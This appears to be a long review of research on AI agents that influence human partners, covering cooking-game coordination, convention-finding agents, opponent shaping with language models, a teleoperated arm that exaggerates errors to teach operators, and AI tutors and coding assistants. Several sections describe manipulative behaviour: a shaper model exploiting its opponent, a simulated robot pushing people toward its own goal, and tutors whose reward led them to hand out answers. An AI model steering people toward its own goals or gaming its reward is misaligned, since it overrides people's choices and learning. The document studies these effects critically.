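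This control rules out a difference in solo skill, but an agent can also do better with a responsive partner by adapting to them. People sometimes fetch tomatoes for reasons of their own, and an agent that notices this sooner will waste less effort, whether or not it caused the change. The scripted partner never does anything different, so such an agent has nothing to notice. Hong and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by counting how often people fetched onions with each agent. To test for lasting influence, they could have removed the agent's ability to block partway through, at the halfway point, and watched whether people went back to the onions. To test the effect of the plate, they could have counted how many soups people delivered and how many of those were on plates the agent had left for them.

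Instead they illustrate the changes with a few example games. Stefanos Nikolaidis, who led the work on the table-carrying robot, told Science News that he wished they had better documented how the method changed people's behaviour. The examples make it likely that the agent steered players. In one, a player drops an onion to take the plate that the agent has just put down. It is unknown how much of the 50% and the doubling came from moments like this.

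Other studies have used designs that would help. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played a tutorial round and then one measured game with each of six kinds of agent. The researchers picked each agent at random from eight separately trained copies of its kind, so that one lucky training run couldn't decide the result. They also asked people whether the agent adapted to them, was frustrating or often got in their way. Hong and colleagues report no ratings of this kind, although whether the agent gets in the way is an obvious question to ask about one that works by blocking people.

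### What the human players knew

Hong and colleagues describe their human partners as suboptimal, which suggests a mistake, such as a bad habit or a failure to think ahead. But a player who fetches onions believing that all soups are worth the same isn't making a mistake.

The paper says what the players in the recordings knew, but not what the ten people in the tests knew about the changed reward. Science News reports that these ten didn't know the bonus rules, so the agents had to nudge them. In both experiments, then, the agent had information about the score that its teammate lacked. The researchers had created this gap, and it was part of what the agent had to overcome.

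This makes the result less surprising and harder to apply. An on-screen message such as "Tomato soups count double" might have worked as well as all the blocking, but nobody tried it. The agent couldn't send messages, so this wasn't an option available to it, but the comparison would have shown how much influence was needed. The method makes most sense where the machine can't explain itself in time, or where people know the rule and still fail to act on it. These experiments didn't test the second case.

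Because players weren't told the rule, it is also unclear what they came to believe. A player who stops going for onions may have decided that onions aren't worth the trouble, or that their partner wants tomatoes for some reason. If the score was visible, they may also have noticed that tomato soups earned more, and so learned at least as much from the score as from the agent. Only noticing the higher score would give the player a true belief about the task.

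### Leading some partners and following others

Hong and colleagues rewarded their agents only for soup, but the agent in *Beyond Partner Diversity* also learned from simulated teammates that were rewarded for influence itself. These teammates earned a bonus for an action if it raised the predicted chance that another would soon do something with a large effect on the kitchen. Influence doesn't always help, though, and when the researchers simply rewarded handovers, the agents passed objects back and forth without making more soup. The researchers therefore added a step in which the final agent earned a bonus whenever the team's play came to resemble that of higher-scoring teams.

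Thirty people took part in the test. Ten played alone with a machine, and 20 played in pairs with a machine as the third member. Everyone could practise for as long as they liked beforehand, and the game waited for each player's move, so initial trouble with the controls matters less than in the earlier study. In a kitchen that required a long chain of steps, people playing alone with the steering agent averaged 251 points, compared with 217 and 174 with two agents trained to cope with many kinds of partner. Three-member teams also scored significantly higher with the steering agent in a different kitchen, with 479 points against 435 and 423 with the other two agents. These were the only significant gains among six combinations of kitchen and team size. Participants gave their machine teammates lower trust ratings than their human ones.

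An agent can also waste effort by trying to lead a partner who has only one way of working. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) compare the problem to two strangers looking for a common language. Each speaks several languages, some better than others, and a sensible speaker tries a few before settling on one. They define a convention as a set of strategies that work well together, and their agent tries to find the best convention its partner can follow.

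The researchers trained the agent in stages. Each partner in the first set stuck to a single convention. Partners in the second set could adapt, but each had learned only some of the conventions, up to a ceiling that varied by partner. The final agent trained with both sets without being told which kind of partner it had. It learned to start with the most valuable convention and observe the partner's response. With an adaptable partner, it kept signalling the best option, then the second best if the partner couldn't manage the first. With a rigid partner, it switched to following the partner's convention, much as the table-carrying robot did after a few refusals.

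Sriraman and colleagues measured efficiency, the team's score as a percentage of the best score possible with that partner. They used two games, one in which players try to choose matching actions and one in which they try to meet at a landmark. In both games, some options are worth more than others.

| Partner | Matching game: ConventionPlay | Matching game: best other agent | Meeting game: ConventionPlay | Meeting game: best other agent |
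|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks to one convention | 60% | 48% | 96% | 94% |
| Can adapt, within limits | 75% | 65% | 89% | 81% |
| A copy of the agent itself | 60% | 92% | 65% | 64% |

The other agents often settled for the first convention that worked, even when their partner could have used a better one. When all the conventions were worth the same, ConventionPlay had little or no advantage, which makes sense because there was nothing to gain by leading.

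The last row shows that two copies of ConventionPlay did much worse together in the matching game than two copies of the best rival. Perhaps each kept trying to lead the other. ConventionPlay might have similar trouble with a person who likes to lead, but these tests used only simulated partners.

ConventionPlay assumes that its partner's abilities are fixed and only affects which of them the partner uses. This is a narrower kind of influence than teaching a partner a new habit, and it means the agent can't lead a partner to a convention they don't already know.

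### The same foresight in games with opposing interests

In all these cooking and matching games, both partners earn the same score, so an agent that raises its own reward raises its partner's too. Research on opponent shaping doesn't assume shared rewards. An opponent-shaping agent anticipates how another learning program will update itself after each game and acts to steer those updates. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried this with language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*.

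The main example was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect every round. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, learned to defect against each other and each got 1 point a round.

The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper. The pair played five 20-round games in a row. The ordinary learner updated itself after every game to earn more in games like the last one. The shaper updated only after all five, to earn more over the whole series, which spanned several of the learner's updates. It also saw a running count of how both had played.

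| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (one side's gain is the other's loss) | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken (going straight pays if the other swerves) | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt (the best outcome needs both players) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper if both cooperate | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

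In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got almost the maximum of 4 points a round. Its opponent had learned to cooperate for 0.10 points, though it would have got at least 1 by always defecting. Over the course of training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually. Opponents that started out less cooperative needed a longer period of cooperation before the shaper could exploit them.

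This came from training on reward across the opponent's updates, not from the extra information alone. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a running count within each game, both players still ended up defecting.

In the bottom two rows of the table, the same method helped both players. In the stag hunt, the shaper led its opponent to the outcome that was best for each of them. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6. The opponent then averaged 2.86, compared with 0.10 against the exploiting shaper. Whether the shaper's reward depended on the other player doing well determined whether it exploited or helped that player.

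These were small models choosing between two words in very simple games, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to larger models or open conversation. Other work suggests that training can make language models exploitative without deliberate shaping. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), standard reinforcement learning made initially cooperative models opportunistic and able to exploit even advanced models. A training method that accounted for the other player's learning produced agents that cooperated more and were harder to exploit.

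The shaper in these experiments needed an opponent that went through several rounds of training, whereas people adapt in the middle of a game. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that also adapt mid-game, by inferring from the first few rounds what kind of player they face. The researchers froze one such program and trained a second against it. The second learned to exploit the way the first one adapted and got the larger share of the reward.

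But when Weis and colleagues trained two exploiters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. The same happened when programs trained against a mixture of learning and fixed opponents without knowing which they had. In these experiments, cooperation came from both sides being able to resist exploitation. Someone playing a single game with a trained shaper would not have had comparable training, and none of these opponent-shaping studies included human players.

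## A robot arm that teaches its operator how it moves

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) tried to change people's beliefs about how a robot moves, whereas the agents in the cooking game changed what people did without representing their beliefs. They studied teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. A new operator doesn't know how the robot arm responds to commands. If one of its motors is weak, the arm keeps falling short in one direction, and the operator has to learn to push further that way. Most people work this out eventually by watching the arm, but the researchers wanted the arm to move in ways that would teach them sooner.

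To teach its operator, the robot has to predict how each movement will change what the operator believes. Earlier robotics researchers usually assumed a rule for how people learn, such as Bayesian updating. Tian and colleagues instead fitted the rule to recordings of people learning.

### The learning rule

In their model, the person's internal model is a short list of numbers, θ. For the arm, these are the person's estimates of how strongly it responds to commands and how much it lags. The estimates change with experience:

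θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, x₀, …, xₜ₊₁, h₀, …, hₜ)

Here θ₀ is what the person believed at the start, each x is the state of the arm and its surroundings at one moment, and each h is a command the person gave. The learning rule f takes the starting belief and everything the person has seen and done so far, and returns their next belief. The robot's actions aren't in the equation, but they affect where the arm goes and therefore what the person sees.

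Nobody can observe θ directly, so the researchers inferred it from people's commands. They assumed that people act nearly optimally on what they believe:

P(h | x, θ) ∝ exp Q(x, h; θ)

Q is the total reward the person would expect from giving command h in state x if their beliefs were true. The person is more likely to give commands that look better to them, but no command is certain. If one command's expected reward is one point higher than another's, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to give it. An operator who thinks the arm has no lag will aim straight at the goal, while one who thinks it drifts left will aim to the right of it. If an operator's aim changes, that is therefore evidence that their beliefs about the arm have changed.

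The person in this model plans as if the robot contributed nothing, and never gives a command just to see what will happen. Real operators may well wiggle the arm to test it, but under the model's assumptions the wiggle could only be noise or the result of a strange belief about the arm.

### Fitting the rule to recordings

The recordings show people using an unfamiliar robot for the first time. The learning rule is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The software runs the current version of the rule on a recording to predict the person's belief at every step. It then calculates how likely someone with those beliefs would have been to give the commands the person actually gave, and adjusts the network to make those commands more likely. It repeats this many times over all the recordings.

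Every belief implies a different best way of controlling the arm, so the software would have to solve a new planning problem for every step of every recording, and solve them all again after each adjustment. Tian and colleagues avoided this with a linear-quadratic approximation. "Linear" means that the arm's next position is a weighted sum of its current position and the command, so doubling the command doubles its effect. "Quadratic" means that the penalty for being away from the goal grows with the square of the distance, and the penalty for effort with the square of the command. Control engineers have long had a standard method for finding the best command in such problems, which lets the software quickly work out what a person with any given belief would probably do and how a slightly different belief would change that.

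The approximation limits how the modelled person acts but not how they learn, since the network can represent many different learning rules. It suits an arm moving over a table better than a car in traffic, and Tian and colleagues leave the traffic case for later work. They also warn about people who don't act nearly optimally. If operators are shortsighted, for example, the network will treat the effects of this as beliefs about the arm, and the robot may then influence them in unintended ways.

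### Why the robot exaggerates

The arm carries out an equal blend of two commands, u = 0.5h + 0.5g, where h comes from the person and g from the robot. When the robot is teaching, its reward at each step is

−‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − h‖²

where θ* is the truth about the arm. The first term penalises the gap between the person's beliefs and the truth, and the second penalises the robot for departing from what the person asked for. Nothing in this reward depends on finishing the task, so the robot loses nothing if the arm misses its target while the person is learning.

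Suppose the arm's true lag is 0.15 (the value in one of the simulations) and the operator initially believes it is 0. After each step, the operator moves their belief 30% of the way toward the lag they just saw. The robot can let them see the true lag, or it can add a push that makes the lag look twice as large. This learner is invented, but it illustrates why exaggerating the lag can help an operator learn faster.

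| Operator's belief about the lag | True lag shown (0.15) | Doubled lag shown (0.30) | Doubled for two steps, then true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| After two steps | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| After three steps | 0.099 | 0.197 | 0.152 |

After two steps of exaggeration, the operator's belief is almost exactly right. With the true lag, it would take eleven steps to get as close. But the exaggerating robot is teaching a lag of 0.30, so it has to stop after the second step. A third step would make the operator's estimate nearly a third too high.

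The robot also needs a good estimate of how fast the person learns. An operator who closed half the gap at each step would reach the correct belief, 0.15, after one step of exaggeration and overshoot to 0.225 after two. That error is about as large as the slower learner's after two steps of unexaggerated movement. If the learning rule is accurate, maximizing reward leads the robot to stop exaggerating in time, because continuing would lower its reward and make the person's belief less accurate.

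### Simulated learners and a small user study

Tian and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people, whose true beliefs they could check. One task was to keep a spacecraft upright as it landed, and the other was to guide the lagging arm to a series of goals. Some simulated people adjusted their beliefs a little after every observation, and others did the same but ignored small surprises. The researchers fitted the learning rule to 50 demonstrations for each task and mixed in random robot actions so the data covered many kinds of influence.

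The simulated people corrected their beliefs much faster with the teaching robot than alone or with random disturbances. The robot did about as well as one that had been given the true learning rule. It also stopped intervening once people's beliefs were accurate enough, except with simulated people who ignored small surprises. They never quite finished learning about the arm, so the robot kept intervening.

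The user study used a real arm with seven joints. Participants pointed at a webcam to show which way the arm's gripper should move, and tried to trace a diamond through four goals on a table. Software biased the arm in one of two directions. Twelve people provided the recordings for fitting the learning rule, and ten others did the test. Each of the ten used the arm with teaching under one bias and without teaching under the other, making three attempts of about a minute with each.

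The researchers measured how far each command was from the best one under the arm's true physics, as a proxy for the person's internal model. Commands were significantly closer to the best when the robot taught, F(1, 19) = 12.94, p = 0.001. The paths show that the robot began by exaggerating the arm's bias, which took the gripper further off course, and that afterwards people kept closer to the diamond than they did without teaching. The planner produced this exaggeration because it raised the robot's reward, without anyone having programmed it as a tactic.

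This is good evidence that the teaching affected people's commands, but weaker evidence that they learned faster. The difference between the first and second halves of a session didn't depend significantly on whether the robot was teaching (p = 0.098). The researchers also took measurements while the robot could still alter the arm's movement, and didn't test people afterwards on the same arm with the teaching switched off. All 22 participants were aged 18 to 34 and had technical backgrounds.

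Participants didn't report better performance (p = 0.689) or a better understanding of the arm (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice the difference. Or people may have learned to correct for the bias without forming a belief they could put into words, as often happens with movement. If so, the robot improved their skill without much improving their understanding of the arm.

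### When the robot changes the goal instead

In another set of simulations, the person already understood the arm, and θ stood for what they wanted it to do. In one simulation, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays but hadn't noticed that only one had enough room. In the other, they wanted to reach for a cup in a straight line, while the robot had information that grasps succeed more often if the arm first moves above the cup and then comes down. Tian and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot "knows best".

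The robot's reward was for doing the task its own way with little intervention, and didn't include changing the person. But once its planner included a model of how people change, the robot pushed harder at the start. The simulated person then adopted the robot's goal, which left the robot with less to do. This is the kind of influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe. A comparison robot that assumed people never change also pulled towards its own goal at first, but it eventually followed the person's commands, much as the table-carrying robot did with a stubborn partner.

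These simulations support much less than the teaching study does, even though the equations are nearly the same. Anyone can measure the arm's lag, but when θ is a goal, the "true" value θ* is the goal in the robot's own reward. The researchers also scored the task by that goal, so a person who gave in to a mistaken robot would have counted as an equal success.

The simulated people were also unusually easy to persuade. They revised their goals according to how well each goal explained the arm's movements, which included the robot's half of the command. When the robot pulled the arm towards another tray, they took the pull as evidence that they wanted that tray. They never found out that the other trays were full. A real person might resist the pull or ask what was wrong, but the user study didn't test any attempt to change people's goals.

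The tray example may not involve a change in values. The person wants to put the object down safely throughout, and would presumably choose the empty tray if they knew about it, so a light on that tray might have been enough to change their choice. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe such a person as having a fixed reward and changing subgoals, but they expect that robots often won't represent the difference. Such a robot can't distinguish correcting a mistake from wearing someone down.

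### How people respond to exaggerated errors

Movement researchers had tried exaggeration long before. In *Robot-enhanced motor learning*, Emken and Reinkensmeyer (2005) had people walk on a treadmill while a robot pushed on one leg. They fitted a learning model to each person and used it to decide how much to briefly strengthen the push. People learned to anticipate the normal push about 26% sooner, a smaller gain than the model had predicted. The researchers suspect that people's learning rates changed during the experiment.

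*Visuomotor Learning Enhanced by Augmenting Instantaneous Trajectory Error Feedback during Reaching* (Patton, Wei and colleagues, 2013) describes a later experiment that shows how this can happen. Earlier work had found that people correct about 32% of the error they made on their last attempt, close to the invented operator's 30%. If that rate stayed constant, magnifying each error about 3.1 times should lead people to correct all of it in one attempt. The experiment tested this with 16 people who had to learn to reach for targets with a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. Those who saw their errors doubled needed about a third fewer attempts than those who saw their real errors. Those who saw their errors magnified 3.1 times learned no faster than those who saw their real errors, because they became more cautious within the first few attempts rather than overcorrecting.

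There were only four people in each group, but the result points to a weakness in Tian and colleagues' user study. The 12 people who supplied its recordings had used the arm without any help from the robot, so the data contained no examples of how people respond to an exaggerated bias, and the robot had to extrapolate. Extrapolating seems to have worked with the small biases in that study, but with larger ones people might have started to discount what they saw.

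One remedy is to exaggerate more selectively. *Error Fields* (Aghamohammadi, Bittmann and colleagues, 2023) used a robotic exoskeleton to amplify mainly the mistakes each person was most likely to make. In a study with 22 participants, this reduced errors 264% more than ordinary practice did, but people who had all their errors amplified learned faster.

Making more errors isn't always better for learning, either. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 experiments that compared practice designed to keep errors rare with practice that allowed them. Success rates didn't differ significantly overall, but people with impairments did much better when errors were kept rare. Accuracy was also better with this kind of practice, mainly among children and people with impairments. The certainty of this evidence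 was low or very low, and none of the studies exaggerated anyone's errors. Still, the results suggest that a method tested on young engineers may not suit a patient relearning to use an arm. *The interplay between haptic guidance and personality traits in robotic-assisted motor learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern with robots, in which physical guidance tends to help less skilled people and amplified errors may help more skilled ones. Researchers don't yet know how to choose between the two for each person.

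A robot can use a model of how someone learns either to exaggerate or, as in *Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007), to limit the person's errors. The robot in that study minimised a weighted sum of its own force and the person's stepping errors, so it helped a lot at first and then gradually less. The researchers found that it had to reduce its help faster than the person learned, so that the person always had something left to do. Penalising errors during practice makes sense where a bad step could hurt or discourage a patient. Tian and colleagues' robot could accept worse movements for a while because its objective penalised false beliefs instead.

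### Other ways to plan around a learner

A robot can also use a model of the learner to choose what they practise, without distorting anything they see. In *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026), 36 people controlled a cursor by moving 20 finger joints. To choose targets, the software estimated how well each person understood how their fingers moved the cursor, and simulated how the next few targets would change that understanding. People learned about 23% faster than with random targets, and about 17% faster than with a rule that always picked the movement they were doing worst.

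In pilot tests, the planner sometimes alternated between the same two targets, which people found monotonous and tiring. The model accounted for people's skill but not their boredom. The researchers fixed the repetition by adding some randomness to the choice of targets.

In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) chose which skill to teach without an explicit model of learning. They compared how people drove a simulated racing car with and without automatic help, and treated the skill that improved most with help as the one the driver was readiest to learn. The car then handled most of the driving but left that skill, such as steering, entirely to the student. Coached students cut their lap times by an average of 29 seconds, compared with 11 for those who practised alone. As in the robot-arm study, people didn't always notice that they were learning.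 One student didn't feel any better at driving during the coaching, but was sure afterwards that their steering had improved.

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into the system that shares control of the car. The system steers students towards situations where help makes the most difference, and reduces its help once they get there. The paper criticises earlier work, including Tian and colleagues', for assuming linear-quadratic dynamics when modelling the student. That is a fair objection to how Tian and colleagues modelled the operator's actions, but they left the form of the learning rule open.

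The researchers tested 60 people, half on racing and half on parallel parking, and measured how well they drove without help after practising. In racing, the new method improved lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control. Students who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but had more than twice as many collisions and drove less smoothly. In parking, the new method had a clear advantage mainly when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. Each group had only ten people, and the racing students had just two practice laps, so these results are weak evidence about whether the skills last.

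A related kind of training, in which people learn to demonstrate tasks to robots, can produce lasting skills. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, found that guiding novices improved how well robots learned from them, including on skills the novices hadn't practised. In a follow-up with 20 novices, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, displayed the guidance in augmented reality and then removed it. Two months later, without a refresher, the trained novices still taught robots better than untrained people did. Their robots' success rates were 24 percentage points higher at avoiding obstacles and 39 points higher at handling unfamiliar fruit.

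## AI tutors and coding assistants that help or hinder learning

A chatbot can show a student how to solve a problem or solve it for them. The same language model will do either, depending on its instructions and what the student asks. Practice scores go up in both cases, so finding out whether the student has learned anything requires a test without the chatbot.

### One model with two sets of instructions

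*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a study of nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. During the autumn term of 2023, each class had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

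The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only in what students could use while practising. The control group had their textbook and notes. The other two groups also had a chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with hidden instructions to tutor the student. In the plain version, the instructions included the problem and told GPT-4 to do what the student asked. In the version with safeguards, they told it to ask for the student's own work first, give hints, and never reveal the full solution. These instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces both sets of instructions.

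| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 14 points higher | 5 points lower |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 36 points higher | No significant difference |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. These estimates adjust for students' earlier grades, their teachers and several other factors. In a simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, the exam loss was 3.5 points, or about 11%, which is still statistically significant.

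Bastani and colleagues concluded that students were copying answers from the plain chatbot. In every session, about half or more of students' first messages to it either repeated the question or asked for the answer. By the fourth session, the most common first message to the version with safeguards was an attempted answer. The plain chatbot's arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, also hurt practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem. But there was no evidence that students did worst on the exam problems that matched its worst practice answers, as they should have if its faulty reasoning had misled them.

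If copying caused the harm, a more accurate model wouldn't remove it. The students also had a reason to copy. Practice scores counted towards their grades, so copying earned them marks immediately, even if it hurt their exam results later.

The safeguards made the chatbot more accurate and stopped it from giving solutions away, but the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. It also shows only that the safeguards prevented harm. Compared with students who used a textbook, students who used the safer chatbot scored more than twice as high during practice sessions but did no better in the exam.

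Other studies have found learning gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on four areas of maths. Those who received ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, students in an introductory class learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual lesson. That experiment had fewer than 200 students, all at Harvard. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students with an AI tutor learned more without putting less effort into reading.

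### Developers learning a new library

People also learn on the job, where they usually want to finish the task as well as understand it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were asked to work as fast as they could. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

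Developers who had the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice. People need the same skill to check code written by an AI.

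Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
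| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Developers who asked for explanations or worked from concepts scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Handing everything to the assistant saved only a few minutes compared with asking follow-up questions. But these groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so the curious ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. Random assignment supports the overall 17-point gap, but it doesn't show that asking for explanations would protect the learning of someone who doesn't normally ask for them.

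Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which do more of the work without requiring the user to think about what to ask. The loss would be hard to see from the code because, as Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one used it to practise and the other to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to two in-person competitions that ban AI. The patterns fit the idea that the qualifying rounds let through people who use AI alongside practice and keep out those who use it as a substitute. However, the data are observational, and these programmers were unusually committed.

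*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but record only what they do with AI. Experiments can measure what people can do without it, but only for small groups.

### Giving up sooner after help

An assistant may also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had the solution to each problem, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping a problem suggested that the person didn't want to try.

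| Test without AI | People analysed | Solved: after AI / no AI | Skipped: after AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the effect because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could solve that many without knowing any maths. The second experiment screened everyone with a test before the AI was available, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions. The assistant had the right answers, so its mistakes can't explain the loss.

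In the second experiment, 61% of people with AI reported using it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints solved 76%, and those who ignored it solved 89%. The control group solved 77%. People who ignored the assistant had much the same experience as the control group, so the assistant can't account for their higher score. At least some of the difference between these groups must come from who was in them or from chance, so the hint users' score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

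Losing a useful assistant without warning may also be discouraging. In the second experiment, the control group lost a sidebar too, but theirs contained only solutions they had already seen. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with daily use.

Liu and colleagues call current AI systems short-term collaborators. They contrast these assistants with a mentor, who notices that a student keeps asking for solutions and changes how they help. To behave more like a mentor, an AI tutor needs an estimate of what the student knows, a way to choose the next problem or hint, and a reward that depends on what the student can do later.

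### Estimating what the student knows

Many tutoring programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s that treats each skill as something the student either has or lacks. Let p be the program's current estimate of the chance that the student has the skill. A student who has it may still slip and get a problem wrong, with probability s, and a student who lacks it may guess right, with probability g. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

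p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g].

Suppose p is 0.5, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.82, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.11. The program then raises the estimate slightly, because the student may have learned something from the problem.

A chatbot that gives out answers spoils this estimate. If a student who lacks the skill can get the right answer from the chatbot 90% of the time, g rises to 0.9, so a correct answer is no longer evidence of the skill and the estimate stays at 0.5. The result is worse if the program keeps g at 0.2, because it will then treat copied answers as mastery and move on to harder material.

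### Two rewards that favour different actions

Suppose two students are stuck, and the tutor can show each of them the full solution or give a hint. One student already understands part of the method, while the other has only just encountered it.

| Student | Tutor's action | Gets this problem right | Solves a similar one alone next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows part of the method | Shows the solution | 95% | 30% |
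| Knows part of the method | Gives a hint | 60% | 50% |
| New to the method | Shows the solution | 95% | 25% |
| New to the method | Gives a hint | 10% | 15% |

A tutor rewarded for immediate correctness shows both students the solution. One rewarded for unaided success next week gives the first student a hint, because that student's chance of success is 50% after a hint and 30% after seeing the solution. It still shows the solution to the beginner, who can't do much with a hint but can study a worked example. Rewarding later success can therefore still lead a tutor to give answers.

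Designers may want to count both outcomes. If w is the weight on next week's success and 1 − w the weight on today's, the hint is better for the first student when

0.60(1 − w) + 0.50w > 0.95(1 − w) + 0.30w,

which is true when w is above about 0.64. If later success makes up only half of the reward, the tutor will still give the solution away.

### Training a language model to tutor

Nobody can wait a week for a human exam after each of the many thousands of conversations that training requires. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used a second language model as the student. Their tutor, a version of the small open model Qwen2.5, held eight conversations about each maths problem, and reinforcement learning made the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for a conversation was

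r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ.

r_sol is the share of attempts in which the simulated student solved the problem after the conversation. r_ped is 1 if all the language-model judges accepted the teaching and 0 if any objected, for instance because the tutor had revealed the answer. The designer sets λ, the penalty for an objection.

Suppose the simulated student is right every time after being told the answer, and 60% of the time after hints. With no penalty, telling earns 1 and hinting earns 0.6 on average. A penalty of 0.75 for telling reduces its reward to 0.25, which makes hinting the better choice. Training with the penalty likewise moved the tutors from telling to hinting.

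| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Rewarding the tutor for the student's success (r_sol) made it give away the answer three times as often as before. This happened because the simulated student answers the same problem with the whole conversation still in view, so it can copy the solution. Although r_sol is given after the conversation, it measures immediate correctness rather than what the student has learned.

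*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) favours tutor messages that a model predicts will lead to a correct reply in the student's next turn, without considering later turns. It also uses a separate rating of teaching quality as a check. A leading question that nearly gives away the answer could score well on the predicted correctness of the student's reply.

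*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) introduces a newer system, EDUARDO, which rewards the tutor for how much the simulated student learns. The paper shows that even this reward favours teaching over telling only if the designers measure learning in the right way. The researchers tested whether the learning carried over to closely related maths problems. They used the same method to train open models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. On MathDial, a collection of maths conversations between human teachers and simulated students, the largest model scored highest for teaching quality of all the tutors tested and had the highest win rate against the human teachers' replies.

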